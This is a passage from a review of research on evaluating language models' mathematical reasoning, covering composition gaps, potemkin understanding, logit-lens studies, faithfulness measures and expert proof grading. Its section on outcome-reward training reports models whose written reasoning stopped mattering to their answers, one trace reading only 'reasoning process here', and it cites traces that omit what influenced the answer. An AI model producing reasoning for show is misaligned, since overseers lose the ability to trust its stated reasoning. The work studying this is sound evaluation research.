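|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
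| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.6% | 40.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on wholes | 83.6% | 29.9% | 43.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on both | 88.7% | 27.1% | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 86.4% | 21.5% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.7% | 14.7% | 48.3% | 37.0% |

The composition gap was the largest category of failure for every model. Problems a model could solve once given the roadmap made up only 7% to 12%, and those it could solve only when also given the answers made up 2% to 7%.

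Ranking these models' reasoning by their quiz scores would get the order badly wrong, as the first two columns show. Qwen3-8B-Base and gpt-oss-20b passed the quiz on the same number of problems, but gpt-oss-20b solved more than twice as many whole problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest quiz pass rate but came second on the whole problems. This mismatch arises partly because Wang and colleagues chose problems whose checkpoints Qwen3-8B-Base could answer, which raises that model's quiz score and probably those of its two trained versions.

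### What the roadmap contributes

A longer prompt might help a model regardless of its content, so Wang and colleagues also tried a roadmap from a different problem, general advice on breaking problems into steps, and the right roadmap with wrong answers. In the table below, the main set column shows results for the version of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on both wholes and checkpoints. The other column shows results for Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

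| Added to the problem | Main set, solved out of 354 | AIME, solved out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 | 2 |
| Another problem's roadmap | 78 | 5 |
| General advice | 96 | 5 |
| Right roadmap | 123 | 17 |
| Right roadmap, wrong answers | 119 | 14 |
| Right roadmap, right answers | 140 | 15 |

On AIME, the model solved 45% of the problems at least once in eight attempts when given the right roadmap, compared with 13% when given a wrong or general one. Single attempts succeeded 24% of the time with the right roadmap and 2% with either substitute. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the right roadmap raised the success rate of single attempts from 10% to 38%, while the substitutes left it at 8% and 10%. So the content of the roadmap matters, and these models often fail to identify which quantities to work out.

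The checkpoint answers matter much less. On AIME, the model did about as well with wrong answers as with right ones, and no better with either than with the roadmap alone. On the main set, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 163 problems when given right answers and 160 when given wrong ones. These models may have ignored or corrected the answers they were given and worked from the list of steps. The wrong answers came from other problems, so they may also have been easy to recognise as wrong.

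The AIME result shows that a good plan helps a weak model solve problems, including some whose parts it can't answer separately. It isn't evidence of a composition gap, because Qwen3-8B passed every checkpoint on only 1 of the 38 problems, so the gap contains a single problem. On most of the problems it solved with the roadmap, the model had failed at least one checkpoint on its own. The problems are also hard only for a model of this size. Qwen3-8B failed all four screening attempts on 38 of the 60 AIME problems, but gpt-oss-20b did so on only 10.

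### Does the composition gap survive inspection?

The shares of 33% to 48% come from a selected set of problems, so they are not general rates. Wang and colleagues started with 1,024 problems that had usable roadmaps and kept the 731 where Qwen3-8B-Base passed every checkpoint but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts. Requiring at least two checkpoints left 354. Qwen3-8B-Base therefore showed the usual composition gap on every problem at the start, but it later solved 76 of the 354 without help when it had new attempts and room for longer answers.

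The 731 problems make up 71% of the 1,024, but this does not establish that the gap is common even without selection, because 377 of them had only one checkpoint, and passing one checkpoint is weak evidence that a model can do everything a solution needs. The rate also depends heavily on the source of the problems. Qwen3-8B failed all four screening attempts on only 7% of MATH500. It did not pass every checkpoint on any of the 35 problems that went on to the full test, so no MATH500 problems fell in the composition gap.

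Grading errors also inflate the gap. The program sometimes rejected correct answers in unusual forms, and some reference answers were wrong or garbled. GPT-5.5 reviewed the problems in each model's composition gap and attributed 22% to 29% of them to such errors. Removing these problems gives the lower range of 24% to 37%, but that range is uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed some of the same problems and attributed 20 of them to grading errors. GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of those 20, and its overall agreement with the researchers was barely better than chance (kappa 0.14).

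The two researchers had read 100 problems that the version of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on both never solved at any level of help. They judged that:

- 50 had a roadmap that left out a necessary step
- 26 had a faulty reference answer
- 18 were genuine failures to combine the steps
- 5 were beyond the model's ability
- 1 had a checkpoint that made no sense by itself

The researchers agreed with each other on only 67 of the 100, and they resolved most of their disagreements by concluding that there was a fault in the test.

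When the same model made eight new attempts at each level, it solved 11 of the 18 problems counted as genuine failures at least once, 6 of them without any help. Wang and colleagues later gave all 18 to Qwen3-8B, together with the roadmap and every checkpoint answer, and graded the responses by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Because Qwen3-8B isn't the model that originally failed, its success doesn't prove that the earlier failures were false. But 14 of the 18 problems had some problem with the reference answer or the answer format. In one, Qwen3-8B gave both parts of the right answer every time, but the grading program read only the second part.

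Missing steps may be the biggest problem. In a separate run, GPT-5.4 wrote full roadmaps for 53 of these problems. The roadmaps averaged 5.8 steps, including the final one, but the models had been given only 2.1 checkpoints per problem. A model that passes two checkpoints on a problem with five necessary steps hasn't shown that it can do every part. A small test with programming problems also suggests that missing steps matter. The checkpoints were helper functions, and Wang and colleagues accepted a set only if a complete program built from it passed the tests. Only 10 of 31 problems produced an acceptable set. Qwen3-8B solved all ten when it had the working functions, so no composition gap remained, but these problems may have been easier than the rest.

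The result also depends on which model writes the roadmap. Wang and colleagues had a second model, Inkling, write new roadmaps for 39 of the problems and tested gpt-oss-20b again. The category stayed the same for 22 of the 39 problems, all of which gpt-oss-20b had solved without help, so the roadmap made no difference to them. Twelve of the 39 had been in the composition gap with GPT-5.4's roadmaps, and none of them stayed there with Inkling's.

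Most of the problems changed category because Inkling's roadmaps had 7.0 checkpoints on average instead of 2.2, and gpt-oss-20b could answer only 53% of the checkpoints alone, down from 94%. It passed every checkpoint on 2 problems instead of 35. So the same unsolved problem can count as a failure to combine steps with one roadmap and a failure to do the steps with another. When passing half of the checkpoints was enough, agreement rose to 29 of 39 problems.

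The effect of help on the parent problem varied less. On 83% of 53 problems, gpt-oss-20b had the same result with either model's roadmap, and this rose to 87% when it also had the answers to the sub-questions. An evaluator can therefore trust the finding that a model needed a plan more than the finding that it could answer every part.

### What would show a difficulty in combining steps

To rule out ordinary mistakes, an evaluator can run the parts and the whole several times each, and compare the success rate on the whole with the chance of getting every part right in one attempt. If a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, independent mistakes would still let it solve the whole about 59% of the time, so they can't explain a success rate of only 20%. They also fall well short of explaining the failures that Karmim and colleagues found and the 29-point gap that Alazraki and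 colleagues found.

This comparison shows only that slips alone don't explain the model's failures. The model may still be missing a step that the quiz left out, or may not have thought of the steps at all. Giving it the plan and all the correct intermediate answers rules out most of these possibilities, as long as someone has checked that this information is enough to solve the problem. The simplest way to check is to have a person or another model try to finish the problem from the same information.

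One problem from Wang and colleagues meets these requirements. It asks for an area, which they verified by hand to be 19/4. Qwen3-8B answered both checkpoints correctly in all eight attempts. When it was then given both answers and the roadmap, it failed the full problem in all eight attempts, answering 5 or 65/4 each time. With the same information, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts. On a second problem, Qwen3-8B again answered both checkpoints correctly every time but solved the full problem only once in eight attempts, while gpt-oss-20b solved it every time.

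These cases are good evidence that the failure exists, though not that it is common. Even these cases leave the final step untested, so Qwen3-8B may be bad at the calculation it requires. An evaluator could check by asking for the same calculation in a separate question that says exactly what to do. If the model gets it right there but not in the full problem, it can do the calculation but doesn't identify it as the step the problem needs, which is how the adding model failed on the dice problem.

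## Does a right answer show that the model understands and uses the step?

A student who works out that the chance of neither die showing a six is 25/36 probably understands how to combine independent events, and will probably use that idea when a longer problem needs it. Evaluators often draw the same two conclusions about a model from a right answer. Both are less reliable for models than for students, because a model can answer a question about an idea without being able to apply the idea, and can apply a step when asked without using it to solve the parent problem.

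### Why a short test works for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept, when nobody could check every use of it. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define haikus wrongly and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

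They express this formally. Let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of items such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

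A person who gets every item in the keystone set right can't have any of the misunderstandings that people have. But a model might have a misunderstanding that no person would have, one that agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone set and differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and they call each item such a model gets wrong a potemkin. They conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if models can have the same interpretations as people. Strictly, the tests are valid as long as models have no misunderstandings that people lack.

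This reasoning is sound, and it applies to quizzes. An expert who writes sub-questions for the dice problem is thinking of mistakes that students make, such as treating dice like cards drawn without replacement. A model could avoid all of those mistakes and still make others that no student would. Finding out how often this happens takes experiments.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They graded the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

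- Classifying: is this poem a haiku? Does the writer of this Reddit post show the sunk cost fallacy?
- Generating: write an example that also meets some extra conditions, such as a given theme or a required word.
- Editing: change an example so that it fits the concept, or so that it no longer does.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. For classifying, the rate is twice that share, so that blind guessing, which is right half the time, would score 1. The overall rate of 0.55 for classifying therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled.

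The last column comes from another test, in which a model wrote examples and non-examples of each concept and later had to classify each one as an example or a non-example. It shows the rate at which the model contradicted itself, multiplied by two, as before.

| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing | Self-contradiction (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
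| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| All seven | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. It would be strange for a person to do all three.

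Some failures in the table are less strange, because the tasks require much more than understanding. In game theory, a model might have to construct a table of nine outcomes, with no number repeated, so that a specified number of them are Pareto optimal (nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse). A person could know exactly what Pareto optimality is and still make a mistake in such a table. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generating tasks on psychological biases.

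Some of the classifying questions also have debatable answers. DeepSeek-R1 got about 9% of these questions wrong in game theory but 41% wrong for psychological biases, where the reference answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post. A model that disagrees with the majority about whether someone is being cynical may still understand cynicism.

### Objections to the potemkin result

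A search of research preprints found no published rebuttal, but Mancoridis and colleagues raise two objections themselves. One is that people might fail these tasks too. They reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. The examples are convincing, but they were chosen to make this point and can't show how often people would fail. Kawabata and Sugawara found that people who had solved a problem still missed at least one of its parts 42% of the time, which suggests that the human failure rate could be well above zero.

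The other objection is that a definition is too small a keystone set. A teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. The researchers therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more classification questions correctly. The larger sets improved the results only modestly.

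This suggests that adding more questions to a quiz may not help much. Suppose a model classifies 75% of examples correctly. It might understand half of the concepts perfectly and guess on the rest, in which case five right answers about a concept would raise the chance that the model understands it from 50% to 97%. But if the model has a 75% chance of being right on every question about every concept, five right answers don't make a sixth any more likely, and the model will get the next ten all right only 6% of the time. The modest gains suggest that these models were closer to the second case. However, ten right answers in a row is a demanding standard, since even a model that is right 95% of the time would meet it for only 60% of concepts.

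Mancoridis and colleagues also conclude that the failures come from incoherence, meaning that a model has conflicting ideas of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves about their own examples roughly 30% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 did so only 2% of the time and still failed about half of the editing tasks. Its errors seem to have some other cause, such as a consistent misunderstanding, the extra demands of the tasks, or disagreement with the graders.

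Finally, they tried a test that needs no human graders. For each question that a model answered correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the model wrote five related questions and answered them. It then made a second version of each answer with a subtle error, and graded both versions. Across nine models, about 31% of the grades were unexpected, a rate of 0.62 after doubling. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

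They describe 0.62 as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and a model can also miss its own mistakes. But this treats every error as a misunderstanding, and someone who knows what third cousins are can still lose count of the generations. The figure is better described as a measure of how often these models were unreliable on material they had apparently mastered. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

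### Looking for the step inside the model

A model may understand a step without using it. For example, a model might correctly answer who directed *Cape Fear*, when Martin Scorsese was born, and when the director of *Cape Fear* was born. It could give the same three answers whether it identified the director and then recalled his birth year, or had learned a direct link between the film and the year.

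In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked inside models to see which of these happened. They used 18 tasks of the form *g*(*f*(*x*)). In the film task, *x* is the film, *f* finds its director, and *g* finds the director's year of birth. Each prompt showed ten examples, such as a film followed by a year, and then a new input. The model had to answer without writing any steps.

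A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each word piece in the text, and after the last layer it converts these numbers into a score for every word piece that could come next. The logit lens is a method that applies this final conversion to the numbers from earlier layers. If "Scorsese" gets a high score at a middle layer, this suggests that the model represents the director in some form before it produces the answer 1942.

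To measure this, Khandelwal and Pavlick ranked all the word pieces by score and took the reciprocal of the intermediate answer's rank, so an answer ranked hundredth gets 0.01. They recorded the highest value in any layer. They mainly tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using cases where the model answered both steps and the whole question correctly.

The results differed greatly between tasks. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, such as *auténtico* for "bogus", the English opposite ("authentic") usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. In the film task, the director did not appear before the year. In 82% of all cases, the value was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate answer was usually either almost absent or clearly visible.

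Step-by-step processing was only weakly related to success. The visibility of the intermediate answer accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22). The intermediate answer also often appeared when the model got the whole question wrong, so its presence doesn't guarantee that the model will use it successfully.

How the model represents words predicted the method better. Models represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. For some tasks, a single fixed shift in this space leads from the question to roughly the right answer. The better such a shift worked, the less visible the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models learn some combinations as single facts during training and work through the steps only for the others. They did not test the role of training directly, but the explanation fits Karmim and colleagues'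 finding that small models learned particular combinations of facts without learning to combine facts in general.

An intermediate answer that the logit lens can't detect may still be there in another form. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with another decoding method and got similar results, though with a weaker link to the fixed shifts (r² = 0.30). In a more direct test, they had the model give the German word for the opposite of an English word, and copied its internal state at the point where the opposite was most visible. They then inserted this state while the model was working on the Spanish word for the opposite of a different English word. The score for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score for the Spanish word for the first word's opposite rose by 0.20. So the model seems to use the opposite to produce the translation.

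This is good evidence of a real intermediate step, but only for the translation tasks. The effects were smaller for questions about companies and their products. In arithmetic, the inserted state seemed to carry the other problem's final answer instead of an intermediate result.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured the composition gap as a share of the cases where the model got both steps right. For the small Llama model, it ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On four of the tasks, it was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, which can reason before it answers. Part of the gap may come from the bare prompts, because the model had to guess the task from the examples. Adding an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" made the gap shrink faster as models got larger, but did not remove it.

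### Looking for the step in the written solution

When a model writes out its work, an evaluator can search the text for intermediate results. In their OracleLadder experiments, Wang and colleagues found many problems that models failed despite passing every checkpoint. They also checked whether models reach those checkpoints without being asked. They had four models attempt 50 of their mathematics problems eight times each, without help, and used a program to search each attempt for the answers to that problem's checkpoints.

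Wang and colleagues found the answer to a given checkpoint in 13.6% to 17.2% of attempts, depending on the model. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since a number like 12 turns up in many solutions. As a control, they searched for the same answers in attempts at the other 49 problems and found them 3.8% to 5.2% of the time. Checkpoint answers were 2.9 to 3.9 times as common in attempts at their own problem as in attempts at the others. When they left out answers that already appear in the problem statement, the ratio rose to between 6.6 and 12.6.

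The models therefore reach some of the checkpoints by themselves. The percentages are probably too low, because a model can write the same result in a form that the program doesn't recognise. But the results don't show that this particular list matches the models' route, because when another model wrote a different list for 39 of the problems, the answers in that list appeared about as often as original answers of similar length.

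Finding an answer in the text also doesn't show that the model relied on it. The control accounts for numbers common in mathematics, but not for numbers likely to come up in any attempt at the same problem, including a failed one. A model may work out a result and then abandon that approach, or settle on a final answer and then write a justification that includes the expected steps. The program would count the checkpoints as reached either way. Wang and colleagues say their count doesn't show which steps a model computes internally.

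### Does the answer depend on the text?

To find out whether a model relies on its reasoning trace, an evaluator has to alter the trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the trace short and make the model answer early. If the model gives the same answer without most of the trace, the answer probably didn't depend on it.

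Suppose the trace has *T* tokens, and let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first *k* tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full trace:

CIR = (1/*T*) × the sum of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T) for *k* = 1 to *T*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

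JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2, where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

With logarithms to base 2, each term is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose a trace has ten tokens. If the guessing model gives 11/36 a probability of 1 from the start, every term is 0, so its CIR is 0. If the complement model gives 11/36 a probability of 0 for the first seven tokens and 1 from the eighth onward, seven terms are 1 and three are 0, so its CIR is 0.7.

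A low CIR doesn't always mean that the reasoning was for show. If a model solves the problem in the first three tokens and uses the other seven to check its work, its CIR will be only 0.2. CIR also measures the whole trace, so it can't show whether the answer depended on a particular step. To test that, an evaluator would have to change the step itself, as Nwadike and colleagues propose.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns whether another reader could get the answer from the trace. A program first deletes the final answer from the trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining text twice, once with the original question and once without it. If *q* is the question, *t*′ is the shortened trace and ŷ is GPT-4o-mini's answer, then

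SR = 1 if ŷ(*q*, *t*′) = ŷ(*t*′), and 0 otherwise

The score for a task is the average over its traces. If the question makes no difference, the trace apparently contains everything the reader needs. But the score also penalises a sound solution that doesn't repeat the details of the question. For example, "Multiply the two chances and subtract from 1" is a reasonable explanation, but it is useless to a reader who doesn't know that the problem is about two dice.

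### What rewarding right answers does to the trace

Yu and colleagues used these measures to study models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, a common method for improving reasoning. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the trace short made almost no difference to the answer.

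On many of these tasks, the model apparently didn't need to write any reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the version that answered directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the version that wrote out its reasoning. On the other tasks, it was 18 points less accurate. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B learned to answer a number puzzle called futoshiki with a trace containing only the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

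Training sometimes raised CIR and SR instead. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the 40 tasks, the two measures also rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This suggests that training makes written reasoning matter when the model can't do the task without it. Parent problems hard enough to need sub-questions may often require written reasoning, but some of the sub-questions won't.

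One of the MATH traces shows why neither measure can replace a check of the argument. The problem asks for the area between the lines *y* = |*x*| and *y* = 3 − |*x*|. Yu and colleagues print the trained model's solution as an example of longer and clearer reasoning. The model describes the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates an area of 4.5 from a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. The answer is right, but the region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). A reader could follow this trace to the right answer, and the model may well have depended on it, even though the argument is wrong. A sub-question about the corners might have revealed the mistake.

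Yu and colleagues also found ways to raise both measures. On eight tasks with scores near zero, they first trained the model on worked solutions by o3-mini, a stronger model. With 512 solutions, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.75. Rewarding CIR or SR directly, along with correct answers, also raised both measures without lowering accuracy. To check that the model wasn't raising its SR just by repeating the question, they removed such repetition and still found an improvement. All of these experiments used short traces and models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in the strongest models.

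### Solving a problem through separate sub-questions

Another way to make a model rely on sub-questions is to have it solve the parent problem by answering them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of doing this. The model either wrote sub-questions and answered them in the same text, or answered each sub-question in a separate context and then combined the answers.

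Answering each sub-question in a separate context produced the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate answers. Writing the sub-questions in one text fell between this and ordinary reasoning on both measures. Faithfulness probably improved partly because a model that sees only a sub-question can't adjust its answer to fit a conclusion it has already reached about the parent problem. But it also can't use the rest of the problem to interpret an unclear sub-question or notice a mistake, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

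The experiments covered four question-answering tasks and one model, which is now several generations old. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also warned that better ways of measuring faithfulness might change their conclusions. Many later studies have examined the traces that models write by themselves. Yu and colleagues cite several from 2025 in which traces left out information that had influenced the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had hoped that training could make reasoning more faithful without making it less accurate. Yu and colleagues achieved something like this for small models by adding extra rewards, though with different measures and tasks.

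The 2023 result gives little support to quizzes, even though both use sub-questions. A model that solves a problem through sub-questions uses their answers to build its final answer. In a quiz with separate conversations, the model attempts the parent problem without those answers.

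## How closely do quiz scores match expert judgments of written reasoning?

Quizzes save experts from reading whole solutions, but the obvious way to check a quiz is to have experts read some solutions and compare their grades with the quiz scores. Unlike a script, an expert can follow an unusual route and notice when the steps don't support the conclusion. But expert grading measures only trace validity, not competence or faithfulness.

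Checking whether quiz scores match expert judgments requires both scores for the same model on the same problem. Suppose experts judge six of a model's ten proofs sound, and the model also passes six of the ten quizzes. The totals match, but the six passes could include all four problems with unsound proofs and only two with sound ones, in which case a proof would be less likely to be sound if the model passed the quiz. Comparing rankings of models can miss this mismatch too, since rankings depend only on totals.

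### Proofs and follow-up questions side by side

IMProofBench, the set of research-level proof problems with automatically scored follow-up questions, comes closest to comparing quiz scores with expert judgments of written reasoning. Its revised version has 77 problems and 129 follow-up questions. Schmitt and colleagues compare the two kinds of score on the 45 problems that have both.

The models work with programming tools, mathematical software and web search. The mathematician who wrote the problem grades the proof without knowing which model produced it. The grade is 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a complete solution. The grader also records whether the proof has each of four kinds of error and each of four merits, such as reaching the correct result. An administrator checks the program's marks for the follow-ups.

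GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 32%. These were leading models in early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. GPT-5.4 also did best on the follow-ups, with 75% on the 45 problems and 84% on the full set, where the score includes partial credit. Schmitt and colleagues show most other scores only in charts. For some older models, they report only follow-up scores, which range from 39.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73.5% for GPT-5.2.

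The 75% and 49% cover different sets of problems, and a proof that earned 2 out of 3 does not count toward the 49%. The 26-point difference is therefore not the share of problems on which GPT-5.4 had a right answer without a proof. Schmitt and colleagues also use a statistical model to estimate missing grades from the problem's difficulty and the language model's results elsewhere.

The correlation between the follow-up scores and the experts' grades is 0.51. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so the follow-up scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the grades. Schmitt and colleagues call the follow-ups a useful proxy for a model's ability and say that expert grading adds essential nuance. That seems fair for a model's overall ability, but the correlation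 is too weak for an evaluator to rely on the follow-ups when judging a particular proof.

Even the correlation of 0.51 may overstate how well the follow-ups identify sound proofs. Strong models tend to do well on both measures, and easy problems raise both scores for every model. Either effect would produce a positive correlation even if the follow-up answers didn't help distinguish sound proofs from unsound ones by the same model on equally difficult problems. An evaluator with all the grades could check whether the two scores still correlate after adjusting for model ability and problem difficulty.

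On the other hand, measurement errors lower a correlation. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. A score's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If the grades and the follow-up scores each had a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation of 0.51 would be corrected to 0.51/0.7 ≈ 0.73. The 0.7 is only an example, but neither score can be very precise with just a few follow-ups per problem and a four-point grade.

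A faulty argument can earn marks, as happened on the problem about counting stable graphs, whose follow-ups ask for the number when *g* is 3, 8 and 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out the numbers for *g* = 2, 3 and 4, but then claimed without justification that the formula must be quadratic, when it is cubic. It still earned part of the credit because its answer for *g* = 3 was right.

The choice of follow-ups matters a lot here. The model worked out three numbers, 2, 9 and 21, and the quadratic through them gives 119 when *g* is 8, close to the right answer of 114. When *g* is 10,000, the quadratic gives about 250 million instead of about 111 billion. A follow-up about a small case may only test whether the model can count, while a large case is much harder to get right with a wrong formula.

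A model can also answer some follow-ups by calculation instead of proof. For example, a program that lists every graph for *g* = 8 answers one of them but doesn't establish the formula for all *g*. With tools, Grok 4's follow-up score rose from 43.1% to 57.5% and GPT-5.2's from 63.1% to 73.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. Schmitt and colleagues made this comparison only for the follow-ups, so it doesn't show whether the proofs improved as much.

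### How far experts agree with one another

Schmitt and colleagues also had several people grade the same solutions to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and within one point of each other in 89.6%. Two people grading at random on a four-point scale would agree exactly 25% of the time and be within one point 62.5% of the time. The 89.6% figure is therefore less impressive than it looks, especially since one point can be the difference between major progress and a complete proof.

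The graders agreed most on whether the final result was correct, which a script could have checked. They gave the same verdict on this in 93.7% of pairs, but in only 66.7% on whether the proof contained faulty logic, which is the main reason to ask experts. If each grader found faulty logic in 30% of proofs, they would agree 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.21. The 30% is an assumption, but agreement was clearly much weaker on the logic than on the result.

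The study may underestimate the quality of the main grades. Some of the people who gave second grades didn't know that a theorem cited in the proof really exists, so they marked a correct solution as wrong. The problem writers know their own fields better and should make this mistake less often. But when a problem's writer is the only person who can grade a proof reliably, nobody else can easily check whether the writer graded an unfamiliar approach too harshly.

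Graders can agree more closely when they share a marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five people with experience of mathematics competitions graded 435 model-written proofs for competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. When more than one person graded a proof, their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, compared with 34% for random grading.

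However, a marking scheme is also a kind of reference decomposition. For one problem about polynomials, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable. The experts also had instructions to credit other valid routes. Even so, if a quiz and a marking scheme come from the same list of steps, their scores will agree partly because both leave out the same things.

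### What counts as a flawed solution

How well a quiz matches expert judgment also depends on whether the experts count errors that leave the argument valid. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 24 reached the right answer despite an error, but only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument.

The larger figure follows from their rule for labelling errors. They marked the earliest false statement, even if the model later corrected it or never used it. The model could try an approach and abandon it without this counting as an error, as long as it made no false claims. Annotators therefore didn't have to judge how much each mistake mattered, which is harder to agree on. However, a slip in an abandoned calculation counts as much as a broken argument under this rule.

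An evaluator could reach opposite conclusions about a quiz by changing the definition of a flawed solution. Suppose a model fails the quiz on all 22 solutions with harmless errors and passes it on the two with bad arguments. The quiz would detect 92% of the flawed solutions under the broad definition but none under the narrow one, which would also make all 22 failures false alarms.

One of the two bad arguments concerned the vibration of a violin. The other was in a problem about how many of a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, are below 14. The model wrote that the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs, but the two it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the final count was right despite the error. A sub-question asking for both values might well have exposed it.

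The counts of 24 and two are both uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels by physicists with labels from a debate between two models. The two sets of labels agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both located an error at a particular step, they matched on the step 51.4% of the time, compared with the 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

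### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose judging a written solution without an expert by testing whether it helps a model answer related questions. They reason that a correct solution contains a method that works on similar problems, while an incorrect one is more likely to mislead the model.

For the dice problem, the related question could be the version with eight-faced dice. A model that reads the counting model's solution can adapt it and get 15/64. If it follows the adding model's solution, it gets 1/4. The guessing model's bare answer of 11/36 gives it no method to adapt, so the test could separate counting from guessing, which the original quiz could not.

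The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a hard problem *Q* and a candidate solution *C*.
2. Find related questions whose answers are known.
3. Give a model *Q*, *C* and one related question, and have it try the question many times.
4. Score *C* by the share of correct answers, averaged over the related questions.

With *N* related questions and *T* attempts at each, the score is

U(*C*) = (number of correct answers) / (*N* × *T*)

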